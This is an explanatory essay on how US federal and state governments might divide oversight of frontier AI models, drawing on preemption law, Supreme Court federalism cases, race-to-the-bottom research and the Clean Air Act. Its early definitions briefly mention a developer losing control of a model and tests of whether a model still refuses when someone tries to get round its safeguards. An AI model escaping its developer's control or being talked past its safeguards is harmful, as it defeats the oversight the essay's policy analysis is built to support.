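# Dividing frontier AI oversight between the federal government and the states: lessons from air pollution, nuclear materials and pipeline law

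## How federal and state governments share regulatory power

In the United States, Congress and federal agencies make rules for the whole country, and each state makes rules for its own territory. A company that sells nationwide must obey all of them unless federal law displaces the state rules. States passed the first laws on the most capable AI models, and Congress is now debating whether to replace those laws, build on them or leave them alone.

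Congress has also had to decide how to divide oversight of air pollution, nuclear materials and pipelines between the federal government and the states. In each case it chose a form of cooperative federalism, in which federal law sets the terms and states carry out part of the programme under federal supervision. These three programmes provide useful evidence on how a similar division might work for AI, but understanding that evidence requires some technical and legal vocabulary.

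### What there is to oversee

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most US laws and bills on the subject use that threshold. It is crude because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do, but a company can calculate the number before training starts. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and a "large" frontier developer also passes a revenue or spending threshold, which differs from law to law.

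These laws target catastrophic risk, which most of them define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a frontier model. They don't cover most of the AI issues people argue about, such as hiring software, insurance decisions and political deepfakes. States regulate some of those under other laws.

Governments could divide three tasks between them. One is model evaluation, which means testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards work. A tester might check whether the model gives real help towards making a biological weapon, and then whether it still refuses when someone tries to get round its safeguards. Developers can run these tests themselves, and so can the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Some proposals would add independent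 verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by government to assess how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell the government when something has gone badly wrong. The usual trigger is a "critical safety incident", such as a developer losing control of a model or the theft of the model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Definitions also differ by law.

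Licensing means that a company may not do something, such as train or release a model, until a government gives permission, and that the government can attach conditions to the permission or revoke it. It is the most restrictive of the three tasks because a regulator can keep a model off the market by not acting on a licence application, whereas ignoring an incident report does not stop the company.

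### When federal law displaces state law

States can regulate without anyone's permission because they hold the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but one of them, the power over interstate commerce, is very wide. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. As Rubenstein explains in *Federalism & Algorithms*, a 2025 law review article, the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law, so the states may regulate AI until Congress does.

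Preemption comes in several kinds, which Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, set out for members of Congress.

Express preemption happens when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. Since 1978, for example, federal law has barred states from regulating airline fares, and the Supreme Court held that this also bars them from policing how airlines advertise fares. How much a statute displaces depends heavily on its wording. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject is very broad. A clause that displaces them only where a federal rule is already "covering" the subject is narrower. Under such a clause, federal speed limits blocked a lawsuit claiming that a train went too fast, but federal rules on level crossings did not block the same plaintiff's claim about inadequate warning devices. A third common formula displaces any state requirement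 "in addition to, or different than" the federal one. It displaced a set of California slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of avocados with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado there, and federal law would override the state law. Courts also strike down state laws that merely obstruct Congress's goals, a much looser test that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon.

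Field preemption happens when federal regulation covers a whole subject, so that states cannot regulate it even with rules that match the federal ones. Aircraft noise is one such field, so a city cannot write its own aircraft noise rules. The registration of foreign nationals is another, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break the federal registration rules.

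The result in the Arizona case would have been different under an "in addition to, or different than" clause. The Supreme Court has read two such clauses to let a state enforce a rule identical to the federal one, and even to let injured people claim damages that federal law does not offer. So if Congress sets a single national rule for AI, it still has to decide whether the states may help enforce it.

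A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a state may require cleaner water than the federal standard but may not allow dirtier water, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group. Duke University (2022) says a statute usually sets a floor by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which lists the state laws the federal statute leaves in force. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may not exceed or add to. Federal car safety standards are an example, since a state may not set its own standard for the same aspect of a car's performance unless it is identical to the federal one.

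The car safety statute also has a savings clause, which says that meeting the federal standard does not "exempt any person from any liability under common law". The clause preserves some suits by drivers hurt by a bad design, but not all. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a suit against Honda over a car with no driver's airbag. It agreed that the preemption clause did not cover the suit, but found that federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints, and that a jury verdict requiring airbags would have taken that choice away. In 2011 the Court let a similar suit over a seatbelt go ahead, because the choice in that case had not mattered much to the regulators. If Congress used the same words to preserve lawsuits against AI developers, it would be similarly uncertain which suits could go ahead.

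States also cannot rely heavily on the "presumption against preemption", the idea that courts should not read a federal law as overriding the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court invokes the presumption in some cases and ignores it in others, and a 2016 decision suggested that it no longer applies to express preemption clauses. Lower courts disagree about how much of it remains.

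### Why Congress cannot simply give the states orders

Congress can override state law, but it cannot order a state to run a federal programme. The modern rule comes from a dispute over radioactive waste. In 1985, only three states had sites that took low-level waste, and 31 were short of places to put theirs. Congress passed a law that year to make the other states arrange their own disposal. The law gave money to states that met a series of milestones, and states that missed the deadlines could lose access to the existing sites. A state that still had no solution by 1996 had to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm the delay caused.

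In *New York v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the first two devices and struck down the last, which made a state choose between taking ownership of the waste and regulating it as Congress directed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that this was "no choice at all" because Congress had no power to impose either option.

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to officials. Congress had told local law enforcement officers to run background checks on people buying handguns, and the Court held that Congress could not conscript them even for routine tasks. A later case tested whether Congress could forbid state action instead of commanding it. A federal law barred states from authorizing sports betting, New Jersey repealed part of its betting ban anyway, and the sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018),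 the Court held that the rule also bars Congress from ordering a legislature not to change its law. It struck down the rest of the federal act too, because it doubted that Congress would have wanted those provisions on their own.

Preemption clauses also tell states what not to do, as the betting provision in *Murphy* did, and the airline statute even uses the words "no State". The Court distinguished the two by their substance. The airline clause in substance gives airlines a right to do business free of state rules on fares and routes, and Congress may give rights to private companies. The betting provision, by contrast, gave nobody a right to take bets and restricted no private person. A federal law that displaced state AI rules would have to pass the same test. A law that set national duties for developers plainly could. A bare ban on state AI laws probably could too, if judges read it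 the way they read the airline clause, but it would invite a lawsuit.

The Court gave practical as well as constitutional reasons for the rule. One is that voters should know whom to blame. If a state regulates only because Congress told it to, voters blame state officials instead of the members of Congress who wrote the scheme. Another is that Congress should pay for its own programmes, because a legislature that can shift the costs to others has little reason to ask whether the benefits are worth it.

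Justice Byron White, who dissented in part in the waste case, thought the result perverse. The states had worked out the 1985 scheme among themselves and asked Congress to enact it, and New York had already benefited from it. The majority replied that the division of power exists to protect individuals, so state officials cannot waive it. Congress therefore could not require states to test AI models, even if all fifty governors asked it to.

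### Two lawful ways to bring states in

Congress can offer states a choice. Under the first kind of offer, conditional preemption, a state can regulate to a federal standard or leave the job to the federal government. The Surface Mining Act of 1977 set federal minimum standards for strip mining, including a duty to restore steep slopes to roughly their original shape. A state could run its own programme if it met the minimum. Otherwise, the federal government would regulate the mines directly and bear the cost. The slope requirement hit Virginia hard because about 95% of its coal reserves lay under steep slopes, and a federal trial judge said the state's option was no choice at all.

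The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981) upheld the federal surface mining law. Its standards bound mine operators, not states, and no state had to spend money or take part. The Court added an argument that has supported cooperative federalism ever since. Congress could have banned all state regulation of surface mining, so it was hard to see why leaving the states a role made the law suspect. In 1992 the Court listed several statutes that follow this model, including the Clean Water Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

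A federal offer to let states run oversight has force only if the federal government can do the job itself. A state that declines is supposed to lose control of its industry to federal inspectors. If there are no inspectors, the state loses nothing and the industry gets no oversight. For AI, this would require a federal body with the staff, money and legal authority to take over any task a state declined.

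The other kind of offer is money with conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway funds from states that would not adopt its minimum drinking age. Among other requirements, such conditions must be clear and have some relation to the money's purpose.

Conditions on federal grants also have an upper limit, which the Supreme Court first enforced in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that federal and state governments fund together. A state that refused the expansion stood to lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new funds. The existing money came to over 10 percent of most states' budgets, according to Dinan's introduction to the case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat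 "a gun to the head". The Court let the expansion stand but ruled that states could refuse it and keep their existing Medicaid money.

Roberts did not say how much less than 10 percent would be acceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) pointed out that few federal programmes come near Medicaid's size, so the limit may rarely matter. It would hardly affect a grant programme for state AI offices, which would be a tiny fraction of any state's budget. But a state could easily turn down so small a sum. Congress could tie AI conditions to a much bigger fund, but it would then have to show that the fund was related to AI.

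### Four jobs and who does them

Regulating AI involves four powers. The first is to set the rules. The second is to apply them, which includes deciding whether a model passed its evaluation or whether an event counts as an incident. The third is to enforce them with fines or lawsuits. The fourth is to step in when whoever holds one of the other powers uses it badly or not at all. When the federal government holds this fourth power, it is called a federal backstop. Under the mining law, the federal government set the rules, let any state that wanted to apply and enforce them do so, and kept the power to step in. Congress could divide these powers in a different way for each of AI evaluation, reporting and licensing.

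Many proposals divide AI by subject instead. In *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), David Beier, once chief domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes giving the federal government the lead on national security, cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and leaving data centres, electricity, water and ordinary lawsuits for harm to the states. This would make most catastrophic risk from frontier models a federal responsibility, and Beier treats California's frontier AI law as a good start that a similar federal law could later replace. But this division does not specify who tests the model, who receives the report when someone steals its weights, or what a state may do if the federal agency never acts.

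Most answers to those questions stem from two fears. One is a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract or keep the industry. The other is a patchwork of state rules that one developer must meet all at once.

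## The race to the bottom and the patchwork: theory and evidence

If states undercut one another in a race to the bottom, Congress should set a floor, but if they create a patchwork of overlapping rules, it should set a ceiling. Both fears are claims about what states do, so they can be tested against evidence. Economists and political scientists have tested the race to the bottom on decades of environmental records. The evidence for the patchwork claim is much thinner, and for AI it consists mostly of counts of bills.

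### A game between two states

Suppose two states want the same factory, and each can write strict or lax pollution rules. The invented numbers below measure how well off each state's residents end up, counting wages, taxes and clean air, with State A's number first.

| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by staying strict and 4 by going lax, because the factory moves to A. If B is lax, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by going lax. So A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both states end up with 2 when they could each have had 3 by staying strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require careless or corrupt officials, since each state is doing the best it can given what the other does.

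A federal floor removes the lax option, which leaves only the outcome where both get 3. But if the states enforce the floor, a state can keep the strict rule on paper and send out fewer inspectors, and the same game starts again over enforcement. This is one reason for a federal backstop.

Adler argues in *When Is Two a Crowd?* that a federal floor can also make a state less likely to write its own rules, even if its voters later want more protection than the floor gives. He says the history of wetland rules is consistent with this possibility but does not prove it.

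### Revesz's objection

The game's result depends on the payoffs, and in 1992 Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, argued that nobody had justified them. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, compares a state to a shop that sells firms the right to locate there, at a price made up of its taxes and the cost of its rules. Competition between shops is usually good for everyone, so he asks why competition between states should be bad.

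He relied on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. In it, many states compete for capital that can move freely, while workers stay put. More capital raises wages, so each state relaxes its pollution rules until the wages it gains from a little more pollution equal what residents would pay to avoid it. The 4 in the table never arises in this model, and competition produces the right amount of pollution.

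The model assumes that no pollution crosses state lines and that no company or state is big enough to move the market. Revesz accepted that dropping such assumptions can produce bad rules, but he argued that the rules could just as well be too strict as too lax. A company with market power can get a state to set a lax standard, while a state with market power can impose an excessive one. The remedy for overly strict state rules is a federal ceiling on how strict they can be.

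He also argued that a federal floor may shift the race to other kinds of regulation. Suppose one state has weak pollution rules and strong worker safety rules, another has the reverse, and the two balance so that no company wants to move. If Congress then imposes strong pollution rules on both, costs rise only in the first state, which can win back its companies by weakening its worker safety rules.

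Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes and answers several of his critics' arguments. Daniel Esty argued that states act strategically, unlike small shops that take the market price as given. He added that if states must compete, competition does less damage in areas where voters can easily compare costs and benefits than in pollution control, where the harm is technical and sometimes irreversible. In Kirsten Engel's survey of state officials, nearly a third of the environmental regulators said their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict, though almost as many reported a change in response to a stricter one. She also cited research showing that environmental rules have little effect on where companies locate, and argued that states were therefore giving up clean air for almost nothing in return.

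Revesz answered that relaxing a rule does harm only if the old rule was not too strict, and that Engel's survey could not establish whether the old rules were too strict. He was right, but he had no evidence that they were. The theory shows that a race is possible but not inevitable, and whether one happens depends on how states behave.

### What the studies found

A survey of state clean air programmes, published in 2001, found that many states exceeded the federal standards across a broad range of programmes. If a race to the bottom were the main influence on state rules, states would cluster at the federal minimum. The survey's statistical analysis also found that states strengthened their rules in response to citizens' demands and did not weaken them under economic pressure.

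Later work looked at enforcement, where a state can be lax without changing any rule. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used yearly records of how each state enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. He found that a state's enforcement followed that of the states it competes with for investment. States responded to both stricter and looser rivals, whereas a race to the bottom predicts that they will loosen when their rivals are looser and ignore rivals that are stricter.

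*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) reviews other studies, which reached different answers. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet measured what manufacturers spent on cutting pollution and found that states followed stricter rivals, which looks more like a race to the top. Neal Woods studied the enforcement of federal mining rules and found the pattern a race to the bottom would produce, with states cutting back when they were enforcing more than their competitors but not stepping up when they were enforcing less. Konisky checked whether states with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies were more prone to such a race, and found modest evidence only for those with small economies.

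In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods have since studied 35 years of state enforcement of federal surface mining and air pollution rules together, and this time they found the lopsided pattern. In mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. This is the best evidence so far for the race to the bottom, and it should count for more than Konisky's earlier result because it covers more than twice as many years.

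These enforcement studies all cover states that were applying federal law, so they can't show what states would do without a federal floor. They do suggest that a floor in federal law may not stop the race to the bottom when the states enforce it.

Some states have also bound themselves to the federal minimum. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013) found 28 states whose laws could stop their agencies from protecting waters more strictly than the federal Clean Water Act does. Thirteen had outright bans and 23 had weaker limits, such as extra hearings or written justifications, so eight had both. In the 13 states with bans, the federal minimum is also the maximum for the subjects the ban covers. *State Protection of Nonfederal Waters* (McElfish, 2022) updated the count to 27 and described how one of these laws was applied in North Carolina. After a 2020 federal rule dropped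 some wetlands from protection, the state's environmental commission wrote a rule to cover them. A separate state review commission blocked it, because a 2011 statute generally bars agencies from going further than federal law.

A desire to avoid needless rules could explain such laws just as well as competition. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, tested for competition by tracing when each state adopted one. States responded to adoptions by their neighbours and to cost competition from a wider group of economic peers, which supports the race argument. The trend has continued, with Alabama, Tennessee and Utah enacting laws that make it harder for agencies to adopt certain environmental and health rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Red States’ Sound Science Laws Echo Trump Regulatory Overhaul* (2026).

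These laws restrict agencies and leave legislatures free, so they would not have stopped the states that passed frontier AI laws. But they suggest that if Congress set a federal floor for AI and let states go further, many might choose not to.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

A state's pollution rules reach only the factories inside it, but a state can write an AI law to cover any model offered to its residents, wherever the developer is based. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a New York bill that would have barred releases in the state that posed "unreasonable" risks. Under a rule like that, a developer would gain very little by moving its headquarters to Texas, because it would still have to stop selling to New Yorkers to avoid the rule.

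This removes the gain from lax rules. State A's payoff of 4 came from the factory that moved, and if nothing moves, lax rules bring in no jobs. States are more likely to be tempted to free-ride. If a developer builds one model to meet the rules of the strictest large state, people in every other state get most of the protection without their governments paying for a regulator.

A race to the bottom could still happen over rules that depend on location. A state that required armed guards or special network security at data centres could lose the next data centre to its neighbour. So could a state that required a permit to train models on computers within its borders. Revesz similarly distinguished rules on products from rules on how companies make them. He thought national uniformity made most sense for products that are much cheaper to make at large scale, because differing state rules would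 break up the market. Frontier models fit that description well, since they cost a great deal to train and little to serve to one more customer.

A developer could also threaten to withhold a model from a state, and legislators might give way. That threat is believable against a small state but much less so against California.

For catastrophic risk, harm that crosses state lines is a better argument for a federal floor than the race to the bottom, and it holds even if no state ever competes for an AI company. The Oates and Schwab model assumes that each state's pollution stays within its borders. But if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths would not be confined to the state that hosted the developer and collected its taxes. Revesz himself accepted this argument for pollution, calling such spillovers a compelling reason for federal rules wherever states cannot easily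 bargain with one another.

When a law applies to the product, one large state's rule can also become the national one. President Trump said in July 2025 that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, quotes him approvingly and calls this the Sacramento effect. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, objects that consumers can become subject to the decisions of state governments in which they have no representation, and it includes California's car emission standards among its cases. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia chose to follow those standards. But California's rules for an AI model could reach Ohio without anyone there choosing them, because the developer decides whether to make a separate version for California. The objection about representation is therefore stronger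 for AI than for cars. However, it concerns one state having too much power, and a company that follows that state's rule nationwide faces only one effective rule.

### Three kinds of patchwork

People use the word "patchwork" for three different problems.

Duplicate duties require a company to do the same thing several times. Two states might each require a report on the same theft of model weights, with the same contents, sent to their own office. The company does extra paperwork but doesn't have to change what it does.

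When state rules differ only in how strict they are, a company can obey all of them by following the strictest rule on each point, though this may be expensive. If one state requires the report within fifteen days and another within three, a company that reports everywhere within three days obeys both. If one state is strictest on deadlines and another on what the report must contain, the company has to meet the first state's deadline and the second state's content requirements.

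A developer can't meet contradictory duties, however careful it is or however much it spends. One state might require it to publish the full results of its biological weapons tests, while another forbids publishing anything that would help someone build such a weapon. The developer would have to withdraw from one state or make a different version for each, but it can't publish a document in only one state.

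Differing definitions usually produce duplicate work. R Street complains that states disagree on who counts as a "developer" or a "deployer", and on which decisions are "consequential". A company can assume that it is covered everywhere, though it will pay lawyers to check. Vague duties are harder to classify, because if two states each require "reasonable care" and their courts interpret the phrase differently, a company may not know which state is stricter until after a lawsuit.

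A developer can comply with every state's law by obeying the strictest one, unless the states impose contradictory duties. A federal ceiling would solve all three problems, but Congress could solve duplication with a much narrower law. It could have states accept a common form, or have developers send every report to one office that shares it with the states.

### What fifty filings would cost

These invented figures illustrate how the cost changes. Suppose six frontier developers must each file a yearly safety report. Writing one from scratch costs $200,000 in staff and legal time. Sending the same report to another state, with a new cover sheet and a lawyer's check, costs $20,000. The table gives the total yearly cost for all six.

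| Filings per developer | Each written from scratch | One report, re-filed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 3 | $3.6 million | $1.44 million |
| 50 | $60 million | $7.08 million |

In the worst case each developer pays $10 million a year. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* calls the compliance costs of laws aimed at frontier companies a "rounding error" for them, and these figures are consistent with that. R Street reports that companies were on course to spend about $400 billion on AI infrastructure by the end of 2025, and $60 million is 0.015% of that. R Street is concerned about start-ups, for which the cost would matter far more, but a law that covers only large frontier developers exempts almost all of them.

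The right-hand column grows much more slowly than the left, so whether states accept the same document matters more than how many states ask for a document.

The cost to governments may be the bigger problem. Few people can judge the reports, and if each state office needed five such specialists, fifty offices would need 250 people to read the same six documents.

Delay is also a better measure of a patchwork's burden than money once a release needs a state's permission. Suppose each state decides on time 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are on time is about 86% with three states and about 8% with fifty. A patchwork of licences could therefore delay almost every release, even if no state refused one and every state applied identical standards.

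### Has the patchwork arrived?

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared conflict among state rules for a national AI industry "has not materialized". They based this on a count of the laws states had passed. In 2024, 41 states enacted 107 laws directly about AI. Twenty-two states barred AI-made child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and 16 set up bodies to study the technology. Few of these laws imposed duties on the companies that trained the models.

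Colorado was the exception, with a law that imposed extensive duties on developers of AI used for decisions such as hiring and housing. But Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas scaled back its own before passing it, and Colorado postponed its law's start date. Three states were considering bills with largely similar transparency duties for the most advanced models. Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized". They also thought the case for federal rules was stronger for model development than for any other part of AI policy.

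Their finding predates most of the frontier AI laws now in place, so it doesn't show whether those laws conflict. Later claims should still be tested the same way, by checking whether a developer can obey all the laws in force.

R Street, writing two months later, expected the patchwork to arrive in 2026. It cited more than 1,100 AI proposals in 2025. Most proposals fail, though. By R Street's own figures, legislators in 47 states introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care, and 21 states enacted 33 of them, roughly one in eight. R Street also cited an estimate that Colorado's law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. Even if that estimate is right, it measures the burden of one state's law, and a federal law with the same contents would be at least as burdensome. R Street does not identify two state laws that a frontier developer cannot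 obey at the same time.

Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that variety among the states is useful because independent legislatures come up with independent ideas. He says he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation. This lack of evidence is only weak support for his position, because the laws are new and few people have studied their effects.

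So far, frontier developers face some duplicate requirements and some that differ in strictness, while contradictory requirements are only predicted. If they do appear, Congress could act fast, as it did on food labeling. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after that law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal rule that displaced it. But food companies wanted the federal rule, and Congress had a replacement ready. By contrast, as Weinberg points out, Congress has still not passed a general online privacy law after three decades of the commercial internet.

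## The Clean Air Act: federal standards, state plans and the California exception

The Clean Air Act sets minimum federal standards for factories and power plants, which a lax state could lure from its neighbours, and lets states set stricter ones. It bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, which makers sell everywhere, except that California may apply for permission to set its own. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supervises both arrangements, which have existed in roughly their present form since the 1970s.

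### From a federal standard to a limit on one factory

Under section 108 of the Act, the EPA lists common pollutants that endanger health and publishes the scientific evidence on each. Under section 109, it sets a national limit on how much of each pollutant outdoor air may contain. Six pollutants have limits: ozone (the main ingredient of smog), particles, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and lead. The limits must protect public health with a margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider compliance costs when setting them. The agency must review each limit every five years.

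These limits do not bind companies directly, because no single company controls the air over a city. Congress left the states to decide how much each power plant, refinery and paint shop must cut its emissions. The Act gives each state "the primary responsibility" for its own air, according to the extracts collected in *Revised Clean Air Act Key SIP Provisions*.

Each state does this through a state implementation plan. Section 110, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gives a state three years from a new or revised standard to hold public hearings and submit its plan. The plan must contain enforceable limits on polluters, timetables, air monitoring and a permit programme for new plants. It must also assure that the state has the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. Large polluters pay fees that cover the cost of reviewing their permits, so the state's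 own budget doesn't have to cover the whole cost of oversight.

Suppose a state must cut 100 tonnes of pollution a day to meet the ozone limit. It could cut 80 tonnes from power plants and 20 from factories, or it could require no cuts from power plants and make cars pass emissions tests. The EPA has to accept either plan if it meets the standard and the Act's other requirements. The agency also can't reject a plan for being too strict. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a state may adopt a plan even if companies say they can't afford it or don't yet have the technology to meet it.

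Once the EPA approves a state's plan, the plan's limits become federal law as well as state law. If the state doesn't enforce them, the EPA or private citizens can still take polluters to court, but they have to notice the violation and pay for the lawsuit.

### Deadlines, sanctions and federal plans

If the state and the EPA both take all the time the Act allows, a rejected plan runs on this timetable.

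| Step | Time allowed | Years since the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| State submits its plan | 3 years | 3 |
| EPA checks that the plan is complete | 6 months | 3.5 |
| EPA approves or rejects it | 12 months | 4.5 |
| EPA writes a federal plan to replace a rejected one | 2 years | 6.5 |

Putting a binding plan in place for an unwilling state can take six and a half years even if everyone meets their deadlines, and companies then need time to install equipment. The EPA must review the standard every five years, so it can set a new limit before the plan for the old one takes effect.

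The deadlines often slip further. Plans to control pollution blowing into other states under the EPA's 1997 standards were due in 2000, but in 2005 the agency was still formally finding that states had not submitted them. The same kind of plan for the 2015 ozone standard was due in October 2018, and the EPA took until February 2023 to reject 21 states' plans. The agency's inspector general reported in 2021 that it had reduced its backlog of old state plans but still had trouble deciding on plans in time. Cross-border plans are the most contentious kind, so the usual delay is probably shorter. When the EPA is late, the remedy is a lawsuit asking a judge to set a deadline, which states and environmental groups regularly file.

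Under section 179 of the Clean Air Act, a state that fails to submit a required plan, submits an inadequate one or doesn't carry out an approved one has 18 months to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the EPA must impose one of two sanctions, then both if the state still hasn't complied six months later. A state that acts in bad faith gets both at the 18-month mark. The government prints section 179 alongside the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*.

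One sanction blocks federal highway money for the area with dirty air, with exceptions for safety projects, public transport and a few other schemes that cut traffic. The other applies to companies that want to build large new plants. In an area that fails a standard, such a company must already arrange for other polluters to cut their emissions by at least as much as its plant will add. The sanction doubles this requirement, so a company whose plant will emit 100 tonnes a year needs 200 tonnes of cuts elsewhere. This gives companies that the state hopes to attract a reason to lobby for a better plan, which reverses the pressure to weaken rules in a race to the bottom.

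The EPA has rarely had to cut off highway money. Texas argued that even the threat was unconstitutional under the Medicaid ruling, *NFIB v. Sebelius*, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, partly because highway money is a much smaller share of a state's budget than Medicaid money.

These automatic sanctions leave a large gap because they apply mainly to plans for areas where the air already fails a standard and to plans that the EPA has ordered a state to correct. A state with clean air whose smoke drifts over the border faces no automatic sanction if its plan ignores the effect on its neighbours.

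The federal plan is the backstop, and Texas also shows how it works. In 2010 the state refused to change its permit rules to cover greenhouse gases, so the EPA took over that part of its permitting. Companies building large plants in Texas then needed one permit from the state and another from the EPA. In 2013, with support from industry, the Texas legislature told the state's own agency to issue the greenhouse gas permits, and the EPA handed over the work the following year. The backstop worked because the EPA had staff who could issue the permits, and because companies preferred to deal with one office.

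### Operating permits and the right to be stricter

By 1990 a large plant's duties were scattered across the state plan, federal rules for its industry and the permits it had obtained when it was built. Congress responded with Title V of the Act, which requires each large plant to hold a single operating permit that lists all of these duties. The permit generally adds no new limits. The state issues it for up to five years and charges the plant fees to fund the programme.

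Before a state can issue an operating permit, it must send the proposed permit to the EPA, which has 45 days to object if the permit violates the Act. If the EPA objects and the state doesn't fix the problem within 90 days, the EPA issues or denies the permit itself. If the EPA doesn't object, the state can issue the permit, but anyone who commented on the draft then has 60 days to petition the EPA to object. The EPA is supposed to answer a petition within 60 days, but it has often been late, and environmental groups have sued it over the delays.

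Under this arrangement a slow or understaffed federal agency can't hold up a permit, because its silence counts as consent. The drawback is that a permit may take effect without anyone at the federal level having read it. The previous section's calculation that needing fifty separate licence approvals made delay almost certain assumed instead that an agency's silence blocks the company.

Section 116 also lets a state set its own limits on factories and power plants, as long as they are no weaker than the federal standard or the approved plan. The 2001 survey found that many states had gone beyond the federal minimum in their clean air programmes, though some have passed laws that stop their agencies from doing so.

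### What happened to the air

According to the EPA, combined emissions of the main pollutants covered by the standards, including the chemicals that form ozone and particles in the air, fell by 78% between 1970 and 2023, while the economy more than quadrupled in size. State plans caused only part of this fall. Cleaner cars account for a large share, and the EPA itself ran the national market in sulphur dioxide permits that cut power plant emissions from the 1990s onward. Changes in fuel prices and industry also affected emissions, and their effects are hard to separate from the Act's because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

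Compliance is much less complete than the total suggests. Greater Los Angeles has still not met the ozone limit that the EPA set in 1997. California contains seven of the ten worst areas in the country for ozone, according to a 2024 appeals court opinion quoted in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). California has some of the country's strictest rules, so those failures are due more to mountains that trap the smog and a very large number of cars than to efforts to attract factories. Elsewhere, competition for investment seems to weaken enforcement, as Konisky and Woods found.

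### Pollution that crosses state lines

A state that decides where to cut pollution has an incentive to regulate a power plant near its eastern border less strictly, because the wind carries the smoke into the next state. Section 110 therefore requires each state's plan to prohibit emissions that "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet a standard. The section sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and the EPA has spent more than two decades in court over what the word means.

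Pollution from many states mixes, and in 2011 the EPA issued a rule covering 27 states that dealt with this difficulty in two steps. It first excluded any state that added less than 1% of the permitted level to a downwind state's air. It then required the remaining states to make all the cuts their power plants could achieve below a certain cost per tonne.

An invented example shows why the cost test matters. Two upwind states each add 5 units of pollution to a downwind state, which is 4 units over the limit. State A's power plants already have filters, so removing another unit there would cost $10 million. State B's plants have no filters, and removing a unit there would cost $1 million. If each state has to cut in proportion to what it adds, each removes 2 units, for a total of $22 million. If both must make every cut that costs up to $1 million per unit, State B removes all 4 units for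 $4 million, and State A pays nothing more because it has already paid for filters.

An appeals court struck down the rule because it thought the Act required cuts in proportion to each state's pollution. In *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–2 and held that the cost test was a reasonable reading of a vague phrase. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that a state's duty under the Act depends on how much pollution it sends across its border, not on the cost of stopping it. Scalia's reading of the words was more natural, but proportional cuts are hard to calculate when one upwind state affects several downwind states and each of those receives pollution from a different set of neighbours.

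The Court also held that once the EPA has found a state's plan missing or inadequate, it may write the federal plan at any time in the next two years. The states had argued that the EPA should first have told each of them how much to cut and given them time to write new plans, but the majority found no such requirement in the Act.

The EPA won, but the rule did not take effect until 2015, 15 years after the plans it replaced were due. An earlier federal rule, which a court found unlawful in 2008 but left in force, covered part of that gap.

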